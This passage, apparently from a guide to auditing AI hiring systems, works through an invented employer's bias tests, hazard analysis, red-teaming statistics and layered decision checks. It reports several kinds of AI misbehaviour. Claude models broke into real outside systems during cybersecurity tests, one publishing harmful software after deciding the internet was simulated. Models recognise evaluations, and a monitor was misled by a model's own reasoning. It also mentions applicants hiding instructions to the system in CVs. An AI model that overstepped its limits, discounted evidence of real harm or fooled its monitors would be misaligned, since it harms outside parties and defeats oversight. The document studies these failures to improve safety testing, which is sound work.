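| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse workers | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 1.00 |
| Nurses | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 700 of 1,200 (58%) | 680 of 1,200 (57%) | 0.97 |

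The warehouse has so many applicants that the combined results almost completely hide what happens to the nurses. A nurse from group B doesn't benefit if the system is slightly more favorable to warehouse applicants from her group.

Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants had played online games that the company pymetrics built to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each position, a model compared an applicant's play with that of current employees and either recommended the applicant or didn't. The researchers treat "not recommended" as a rejection, since employers with thousands of applicants were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

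Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reported similarly reassuring totals. But US guidelines apply job by job, and when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants.

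Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance, so the researchers calculated the 10.62% figure using a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. Without it, the figure would have been 17.6%. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, which left 772 positions for the comparison involving Black applicants.

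About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The study also didn't test whether the games predict who will be good at a job, which matters in deciding whether a gap is justified. But pymetrics couldn't edit or veto the research, and the data comes from real applicants rather than invented ones, so the study is much stronger evidence about hiring than most published audits.

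A system can discriminate even if it never sees anyone's race. The pymetrics games didn't overtly contain demographic information, and the company tried to remove bias from each model before using it, but differences between groups can survive in other data, such as how quickly someone plays a game or how long they stayed in their last job.

Even testing every job separately wouldn't show how often the same people are rejected across jobs. In the study, 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were turned down for all ten, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. Some of the models screened applicants for several companies, so a rejection at one automatically meant a rejection at another. The invented employer can't see other companies' rejections in its own records, but it can ask the supplier which other employers use the same model.

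### Testing a language model with changed names

The employer can test its hiring model directly by changing one detail of an application and keeping the rest the same. If the model rejects an application from "Jamal" and accepts the same one from "Greg", the name must have made the difference, unless the model sometimes gives different results for identical applications.

Language models often give different verdicts on the same job application, so a test for name bias needs a control. An employer could run 200 applications twice without changing anything, then once more with different names. If 14 verdicts change with the names, that is worrying if none changed between the two identical runs, but means little if 12 did.

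Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran a large test of this kind on four language models. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with known differences in qualifications, and had 15 experts check the job descriptions and the expected ranking of the résumés. They then varied the names on the résumés, using names associated with race and ethnicity and Indian surnames associated with caste. They found little or no bias from names in any of the models.

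Earlier experiments cited in the paper did find bias. In one, several language models gave higher scores to applicants with female-associated names and lower scores to those with names associated with Black men, when qualifications were comparable. The newer study used different models, prompts and résumés, so its result doesn't disprove the earlier ones. An employer should run the test on its own system with its own prompt, and repeat it when either changes.

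Roy and colleagues did find a different problem when they asked a model to choose between two résumés. The order of the résumés significantly changed which one it picked. This is unfair to individuals even if it affects all groups equally, and it can become a group bias if, say, the software lists applicants alphabetically. Asking for a numerical score avoided the comparison and generally picked up differences in qualifications better than asking for a pass or fail. If the employer's system compares applicants, it could present each pair in both orders and hold the cases where the answer changes.

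A name test can only detect bias that depends on names. It wouldn't reveal that a prompt favouring "steady employment" excludes carers, because changing the name doesn't change the gap in employment. The comparison of real outcomes for each job would be more likely to reveal this.

### Testing the whole hiring process

Small disadvantages add up as applicants move from one stage to the next. Suppose the invented employer follows 1,000 people under fifty and 1,000 people over fifty who start its online form:

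| Stage | Under fifty | Over fifty | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the form | 900 of 1,000 | 810 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Get past the hiring model | 450 of 900 | 365 of 810 | 0.90 |
| Get an interview from a recruiter | 225 of 450 | 164 of 365 | 0.90 |
| Whole process | 225 of 1,000 | 164 of 1,000 | 0.73 |

Each stage passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, but the whole process fails it. An audit of the hiring model alone would find a ratio of 0.90 and miss most of the problem, as well as any influence the model has on the recruiters. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

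*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of a whole process of this kind at Barcelona Activa, a public agency that finds candidates for local employers. An employer sends in a vacancy, and one of the agency's analysts turns it into search terms. A commercial platform, TalentClue, returns matching candidates. The analyst shortlists some of them, and the employer interviews those people. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022.

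Men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-level salaries, women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the rate of men. For women aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, though the data included only 285 of them, and 24% of records listed no gender. European and Spanish law have no equivalent of the four-fifths threshold, so Galdón-Clavell uses it as a benchmark, not as proof of illegality.

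The audit could find these gaps but often couldn't trace them to a cause. Analysts didn't record which search terms they chose or why they left someone off a shortlist. TalentClue didn't disclose how it matched people, and nobody recorded whom its searches had excluded. The agency didn't systematically track what happened after it sent the shortlist to the employer. The invented employer can avoid most of these problems by saving the prompt, the model's verdict and the recruiter's reason for every application from the first one onward.

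The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also changed over time, falling from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022. An audit from 2017 would have been badly out of date by 2022, and an average over the five years would not have described either 2017 or 2022 well.

Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the agency's process, although that age group made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. An impact ratio can't detect this absence, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the candidates' ages with official labour statistics. The employer should make the same comparison for each job it advertises, especially as the job-centre adviser has already told it that older people are not applying.

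## Examining safety

Safety reviewers look for failures that may happen only once in several thousand decisions but do serious damage. Bias tests can miss these because they compare averages over many applications. If the employer's system edits 9,999 applicant records correctly and then deletes the whole database, its success rate is still 99.99%.

Examiners also have to consider deliberate misuse and actions that nobody asked for. Both risks matter more when a system can act. Suppose the employer now wants its system to message applicants and correct their records, as well as propose rejections. Examiners would then have to reopen the review to cover these new permissions.

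### Working through one hazard

Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a *hazard*. Looking for broken parts will not reveal every hazard. The *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can also happen when no part has failed but the parts interact badly. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method that Rismani and colleagues showed to practitioners.

Analysts using STPA first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what, list the ways in which each action could be unsafe, and work out how each of these could come about. One loss for the employer is that a qualified applicant misses the chance of a job. A hazard that could lead to it is a wrong record, and one action that could create a wrong record is an edit by the system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing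 of STPA* (2025) lists four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

| How the action is unsafe | The employer's version |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | An applicant emails a corrected diploma date, but the system leaves the old one |
| It happens and causes a hazard | The system edits the wrong person's record |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system corrects the date after sending the rejection |
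| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The system corrects the date but not the years of experience it calculated from it |

For the second row, imagine two women called Maria Silva apply for the same nursing job. One writes to say she hasn't finished her diploma. The system searches for her name, opens the first match and changes the other Maria's record. The hiring model then rejects the other Maria for lacking a diploma. Layer 1 compares the model's reading with the application form and finds no difference, because the edit changed the form too.

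The search, the edit and layer 1 all worked as designed, but the new permission had made layer 1 useless against this kind of error. Testing layer 1 alone would not have revealed the problem.

The best remedy is to remove the hazard, in this case by not letting the system edit records. If the employer wants to keep the feature, it can make the system find people by application number and add corrections beside the original form instead of overwriting it. Layer 1 should then read the original. The employer should record these hazards in a *hazard log*, a list of hazards with the action for each one and the person responsible.

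### Designing tests that can fail

Each hazard in the log needs a test, and the examiners should write down what counts as a failure before they run it. If the system takes actions, they should test whole sequences of actions, since a small early error can grow into a serious one, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* warns. One reason, according to *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026), is that software often adds whatever a tool returns to the text the model reads, so one result can influence everything the model does afterwards. The Maria Silva test should therefore start when her email arrives and end when the letters go out, and the examiners should check both women's records.

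They should also find out whether their tests would catch a dangerous system. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends a *positive control*, a reference version known to have the problem. The employer could build a version that searches by name and give it to testers without telling them about the fault. If the testers find the mix-up in only two of ten attempts, their failure to find it in the real version means little. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such references, but almost none report how often their tests catch them.

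### People trying to make it fail

In *adversarial testing*, or red-teaming, people try to make the system fail and adjust their approach as they learn. The employer's testers could play a recruiter who wants to help a friend, an applicant who writes instructions to the system in her CV, or a stranger who impersonates an applicant and asks for changes to that applicant's record.

A high success rate doesn't make a team of testers useful. If they count every misspelt name as a failure, they will "succeed" against almost any system. What matters is how much more often they succeed against an unsafe system than against an acceptable one. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one testing campaign causes a failure in an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance for an acceptable one. After *n* separate campaigns without a failure, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

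$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

In one of Kaur's illustrations, *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, so a single clean campaign divides the odds by nine. Testers using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to get the same evidence when distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000. But if *q*₀ is 0.85, a clean campaign divides the odds by only 1.5.

These numbers are invented, and *q*₀ is especially hard to measure, but the comparison still shows why five skilled people may be a better use of resources than a longer list of prompts. Each campaign counts once, however many attempts it contains, because testers learn from each attempt and so their attempts are not independent.

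### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Some tests measure what a system could do if someone tried hard to make it, regardless of what it usually does. Developers of the most advanced models use them to check for abilities such as helping people make biological weapons or attack computer networks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts these abilities into tiers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical threats, for example, if it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create a known threat. Before a release, OpenAI tests the model and compares the results with performance levels chosen in advance. Bias tests also need levels set before testing begins.

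OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools or prompts. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that possibility. This caution is sensible, but the company sets its own thresholds and makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". These judgements can affect whether a model is released, since companies have held models back after safety tests.

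The employer can leave weapons tests to the model's developer, but it needs thresholds for its own system. For example, it might deny the system permission to edit anything if testers can get it to open any record outside recruitment, such as a payroll file. This threshold would apply even if the system never opens such a file in ordinary use.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the employer runs 3,000 test sequences and the system never edits the wrong record. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run 5% of the time:

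$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed it in 1983, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where a small trial may show no cases of a complication that later patients suffer. For 3,000 tests the limit is about 1 in 1,000, which still allows ten failures in 10,000 decisions. The first three rows below use trial counts from *R-BED* (2026), and the last uses one from Kaur:

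| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the employer can't tell from these tests. Whether ten failures are acceptable depends on what they are. Ten failures might be acceptable if a recruiter can undo them, but one deleted database would not be.

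A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. The employer would probably fix the fault, but the repaired system is a new version, so the count has to start again, even if the employer is tempted to count the other 2,999 tests as clean.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the employer wrote 120 test cases and made 25 slightly different copies of each, the resulting 3,000 tests would provide much less information than 3,000 independent ones. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of copies of each case and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *ρ* at 0.1, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1 in 300.

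Published results can be even harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared reports of zero or nearly zero successes on dangerous tasks. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks and gave its model 30 attempts at each. Google's number of attempts varied from 5 to 30. Reviewers can't put these counts into the formula as though they came from the same kind of trial.

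Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. A system that passes tests on tidy English CVs may still fail often on scanned, badly translated ones. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, though, so the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write.

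### Models that recognise the test

Even realistic tests can mislead if the model can tell that they are tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest, so today's models are probably even better at this.

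A model that can tell whether it is being tested when asked may not think about it otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models internally distinguished test prompts from real ones, which suggests that they have this information even when no one asks. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

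There is much stronger evidence that models recognise tests than that this recognition changes their behaviour. It is also uncertain whether any change would be for better or worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. An examiner therefore can't correct for this by assuming that the system will behave somewhat worse once deployed.

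The employer can at least check how easily the model can spot its tests. It could mix 100 invented applications with 100 old real ones and ask the model to pick out the invented ones. If the model gets 95 right, perhaps because every invented applicant has a perfect CV and an address on the same street, the employer should rewrite the invented applications.

### Four tests that reached real systems

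Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. It later found a fourth case, from January.

All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the connection open. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

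In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, the model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

In its September assessment, Anthropic tested how far the model had discounted the evidence. It showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about roughly 1% of them. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model was more likely to acknowledge that it might be real, but went ahead about as often. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated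 outright that the target was live on the public internet.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional company's name. An internal research model concluded that it had reached a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised it was on the real internet, but in most replays it carried on.

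In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now blamed both the open connection and two kinds of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, in which it pursues a task despite possible harm. It found no attempt by the models to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

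Anthropic was judging its own models, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. But its second verdict was harsher than its first, which makes the second more believable.

The incidents also showed that Anthropic's earlier safety tests had failed to detect misalignment this severe. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise with conflicting signs about whether it was real and no permitted way to complete it. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to apply to real use because the testing software encouraged misbehaviour and the models that believed they were in a simulation were right.

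### Keeping tests away from real people

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the correct configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for itself and its partners add several more:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and someone confirms this before each evaluation begins.
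- Testers check that the task has a solution, because a model that is stuck may look for one outside the exercise.
- The instructions set limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims that may turn out to be false.
- A live monitor watches for actions outside those limits, stops the run and alerts a person.

The monitor needs testing too. Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors, which reviewed transcripts after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

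A simple mistake during testing could also hurt real applicants. If the employer tests on a copy of its database and someone forgets to disconnect the email server, up to 3,000 applicants could receive rejections for jobs they are still being considered for. The employer should replace every address in the copy, block outgoing mail, and try sending a message before each batch to confirm that it isn't delivered. These precautions make the test less realistic because no applicants will write back to complain about mistakes, so testers will have to write some replies themselves.

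### Arguing that the system is safe enough

The examiners then have to connect their evidence to a decision. A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes templates made up of claims, arguments and evidence. It warns that older methods assume stable designs and known kinds of failure, which AI systems often lack.

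Part of the employer's safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system is safe enough to add corrections to applications for nursing and warehouse jobs |
| Argument | It can't overwrite what applicants submitted, so recruiters can undo a wrong correction |
| Evidence | The database refused all 200 attempts to overwrite a form; 3,000 varied test sequences produced no correction to the wrong record; five adversarial campaigns found no way round the limits |
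| Remaining risk | Up to about ten wrong corrections in 10,000, some of which recruiters may notice too late |
| When the case no longer holds | The model, prompt, permissions or types of job change |

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI often rest on the developer's failure to find problems just before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not merely because the test planes didn't crash. Without such choices, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made. By this standard, the strongest evidence in the employer's case is that the database prevents a form from being overwritten, because this protection doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

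Kaur thinks critics go too far when they treat safety tests as nearly worthless. If a harm would occur in 1% of trials, 299 clean tests keep the chance of wrongly passing the system below 5%, and seven of the eight public test sets in Kaur's study are large enough for that. For a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 trials, testers would need almost 30,000 prompts, and the largest set has 2,100. For harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean tests would not halve the odds that a system causes harm at that rate rather than at half that rate. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms this rare.

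The two positions are compatible. Tests can support a claim about fairly common failures if they resemble real use and the model didn't see the questions in training, but they can't support a claim that a catastrophe will almost never happen. For the most advanced models, the better-supported claim has been that a model isn't yet capable of causing a catastrophe. This was also METR's main reason for judging the risk from Anthropic's models to be low.

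The employer has an easier option than the developers of those models. It can test whether wrong corrections are rare enough, and keep the system from deleting the database by never giving it permission to delete anything.

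## Arranging checks on each decision in layers

The employer's system proposes about 40 rejections each working day. Its two automated layers so far are the rule that compares records and the AI model that tests the stated reasons. The employer could add more, but every extra check also holds up some good decisions, which a recruiter then has to read.

### Four kinds of check

*Fixed rules* compare facts or forbid actions. One rule might hold a rejection if two records disagree about a diploma, and another might block a rejection if the stated reason is the applicant's age. Rules take few resources to run, anyone can inspect them, and they give the same answer every time. But they catch only problems their author anticipated, and they depend on the records they compare being correct. That is why the employer's rule missed the edit to the wrong Maria Silva's form.

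*Statistical detectors* pick out decisions that look unusual compared with past ones. A detector might flag the rejection of a nurse whose application closely resembles twenty that recruiters accepted. Detectors are much less useful against long-standing mistakes, because another rejected carer looks normal if the system has always rejected carers.

An *AI judge* is a second model that checks the first one's decision. It can read free text, so it can find that "no experience with patients" is false because the applicant mentions two years in a hospice. But it has biases of its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models favored résumés they had written themselves over human-written ones, even when the quality was similar. The bias ranged from 67% to 82%, depending on the model. A judge built on the same model as the hiring system may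 therefore fail to flag a decision that puts an applicant at a disadvantage for writing her own résumé.

Explanations from the system under examination can also lead a judge to approve something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. The judge receives the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive and wrong. The employer's judge, however, needs the stated reason for a rejection to check it against the application, though not the hiring model's score.

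*Human reviewers* can notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, or phone the applicant with a question. They are also slow and expensive, and they often agree with the machine when they shouldn't.

### Early designs for robots

The idea of a separate ethical layer between decision and action is older than today's language models. In the late 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin, with US Army funding, designed an "ethical governor" that sat between an armed robot's decision to fire and its weapon. The robot could fire only if no rule drawn from the laws of war forbade it and at least one rule required it, so by default it held fire.

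With the "consequence engine" that Alan Winfield's team in Bristol tested in 2014, a robot simulated what would happen after each of its possible next moves and avoided the harmful ones. It kept a second robot, which stood in for a person, from rolling into a hole. When two of these stand-ins were in danger at once, it switched between them so often that in 14 of 33 trials both fell in.

Both designs depend on information that is hard to get outside a laboratory. The governor needs the target's identity, and the consequence engine needs a good forecast, which is possible for the movements of a robot on a table but not for the effects of a rejection on someone's life. The 14 failures also show why a check needs a time limit and a default verdict.

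### What three automated checks would do

Suppose the employer adds a statistical detector. The rule and the AI judge each miss 20% of bad rejections, and the detector misses 30%. If their errors are independent, which is the best case because real checks often miss the same things, the joint miss rate is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.012$$

and 6 of the 500 bad rejections get past all three.

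Each check also has a false alarm rate of 5%. A good rejection goes straight out only if all three leave it alone, so the share they hold is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.143$$

or about 1,355 of the 9,500 good ones. With the 494 bad rejections they catch, that makes 1,849 cases. At ten minutes each, recruiters need about 308 hours to read them, a little under a fifth of one person's working year.

A fourth check as good as the detector would catch about 4 of the remaining 6, but it would also hold another 407 good rejections. The employer would spend almost 70 more hours to find about four people. That may still be worth it, but the same hours might do more good elsewhere.

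### One veto or a vote

These figures assume that any single check can hold a rejection. The employer could instead require two of the three checks to object, or all of them:

| Checks that must object | Bad rejections missed | Good rejections held | Cases for recruiters | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 6 | 1,355 | 1,849 | 308 |
| Two of three | 68 | 69 | 501 | 84 |
| All three | 276 | 1 | 225 | 38 |

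The single veto is safest only if recruiters have time for the cases it sends them. If they have only 100 hours a year, they can spend about three minutes on each of the 1,849 cases from the single veto, or twelve minutes on each of the 501 from the two-of-three vote. Suppose they miss half the bad rejections at three minutes per case and a fifth at twelve. The single veto then lets through 253 bad rejections in all, compared with 154 for the two-of-three vote.

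Voting makes sense when all the checks can detect the same fault, as three AI judges reading the same rejection might. It can also still work when one member is corrupted. It works badly when the checks look for different things. If only the rule can detect a misread diploma date, the judge and the detector will outvote it every time it correctly flags one. The employer's three checks mostly look for different things, so each should keep its veto. If too many decisions are held, the employer can lower the false alarm rate of whichever check has the highest.

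### Order, and checks that clear other checks

When any check can hold a decision, the order of the checks affects only how much work they take, not which decisions get through. The checks that take the least work and give the most certain results should go first. This would save the employer little, because the rule would hold 875 rejections and the AI judge would still read 9,125 decisions instead of 10,000.

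A quick check saves much more work if it can approve decisions as well as block them. In Anthropic's design, actions on a fixed list that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without further review, as do edits inside the user's project folder. Everything else goes to a fast AI filter told to block when in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to a slower AI stage, which reasons about them and may overrule the filter.

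On 10,000 real actions, the slower stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some rise was to be expected, because a check that reviews only what another check has flagged can clear false alarms but can't catch anything the other check missed.

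The employer could use an AI model in the same way to re-read its 1,849 holds. If the model cleared 90% of the good rejections and 10% of the bad ones, recruiters would have 581 cases left to review, which would take 97 hours. But 55 bad rejections would go out without a recruiter seeing them, up from 6.

Clearing decisions early also lets some mistakes skip the later checks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of an earlier version of Anthropic's system on 128 ambiguous scenarios. The system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and many of them were file edits that never reached the AI stage. Testers chose those scenarios to be hard, so 81% is not the miss rate in everyday use. The result is still a good reason to inspect a sample of the decisions that early checks approve.

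### Holds and breakdowns

A check should *block* a decision when no explanation could justify it, such as rejecting an applicant for being too old. It should *hold* a decision when the evidence conflicts or the check can't reach a verdict. Every hold needs a person responsible for resolving it, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes. If the employer's software sends held letters automatically after five days, any letter that reviewers don't get to in a busy week will go out as if they had approved it.

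*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit on how many cases AI agents can send to the person responsible for them. Past that limit, the software narrows what the agents may do until the person has caught up. The design has not been trialled, but it addresses a real problem. The employer's recruiters would normally get seven or eight holds a day, or about 75 minutes of work. If applications tripled in January, they would need almost four hours. The employer should then delay rejections rather than cut into the recruiters' breaks.

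A check can also stop working. If the AI judge goes offline, the employer can hold the rejection letters, since a two-day delay does little harm. A fraud system that holds benefit payments may instead have to pay by default, because waiting could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

Silent failures are harder to notice. A rule that compares two blank fields finds no difference and lets the rejection through, so the rule has to hold any rejection it cannot check. The employer can also track how often each check flags a problem. Its rule normally holds about 9 rejections in 100. By chance, 100 rejections in a row with no holds would happen only about once in 10,000, so someone should find out whether the rule is still running.

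### Decisions nobody can undo

Anthropic lets its agent edit project files unchecked partly because the user can review the changes and restore the old version. But nobody can take back secrets once they are sent to an outside service, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company's AI judge is designed never to approve sending them. A user who still wants to send them has to run the command personally or switch the judge off.

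A mistaken rejection can be easy or impossible to undo, depending on the job. The employer hires warehouse staff every week, so it can invite a wrongly rejected applicant back. When it has a single nursing post, it can't undo the mistake once someone else has the job. A recruiter could read every rejection for the nursing post, even those that passed all three checks. The employer could also send the rejection letters two weeks before filling the post, so that an applicant who spots an error can still get an interview.

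### What to log

For each decision, the log should record the versions of the model, prompt and checks, and every verdict with its reason. If the decision was held for a person to review, the log should also record who decided the case and how long they took. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends tamper-evident logs, in which any later change leaves a trace. These records protect applicants who appeal and recruiters whom the employer might otherwise blame for a software fault.

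A log can have a gap even when nobody tampers with it. If processing stops at the first objection, the later checks don't run on the rejected decision, so the employer can't tell whether they would have rejected it too. Running all three checks on a random sample of decisions, even when the first one objects, closes this gap with little extra work.

### The recruiter's own miss rate

Of the 500 bad rejections, the automated checks send 494 to a recruiter and miss 6. If recruiters wrongly approve 20% of the ones they review, another 99 go out. The joint miss rate is then 21%, compared with 1.2% for the automated checks alone. Cutting the recruiters' miss rate from 20% to 10% would spare about 49 people a year, while a perfect fourth automated check could spare at most 6.

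A very high rate of agreement with an AI system can be a sign that reviewers are missing its errors. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That alone doesn't prove they were careless, because the system might usually have been right. But in the employer's queue, about 27% of the rejections, or 494, are bad. A recruiter who approved 95% of the queue would overturn only about 92 rejections and miss at least 402 of the bad ones.

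### How readily people follow AI advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were White men, two were equally qualified men from one other racial group, and the fifth was unqualified. Without AI advice, people chose the two groups at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for a well-paid job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. When the AI's bias was milder, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Some people followed the advice even though they rated it as poor.

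The four main candidates were equally good, so someone who followed the AI didn't have to pick a worse one. The experiment is strong evidence that AI advice can determine close decisions, and that a biased system can spread its bias this way. It is weaker evidence on whether a recruiter would approve a rejection that contains an obvious mistake.

In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's AI judge stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

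These figures come from a company testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But ordinary users don't seem much more careful, since they approve 97% of such requests. However, they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that people pay more attention when they are asked less often and about something substantial.

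Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the task's rules to find. A recruiter might similarly notice a wrong date but miss that a foreign diploma meets the requirements. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also changed more figures that were right. A small bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

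Professionals can instead rely too little on AI advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, some from one that used both, and some got no advice. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most participants would have earned more by following the AI's advice.

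Yet they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and it biased their choices against women and Italians. So overturning a system's decisions often doesn't prove that the review is good, because a recruiter who overturned half of them at random would catch the bad ones only by chance.

### The case for keeping people in the process

People don't always defer to a machine's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output too much, and four that didn't. All four used experts doing a task that fitted their work. The bias was also much weaker in other studies that used experts on realistic tasks. Many of the worst results come from online workers with no stake in the answer, so an experienced nursing recruiter may do much better.

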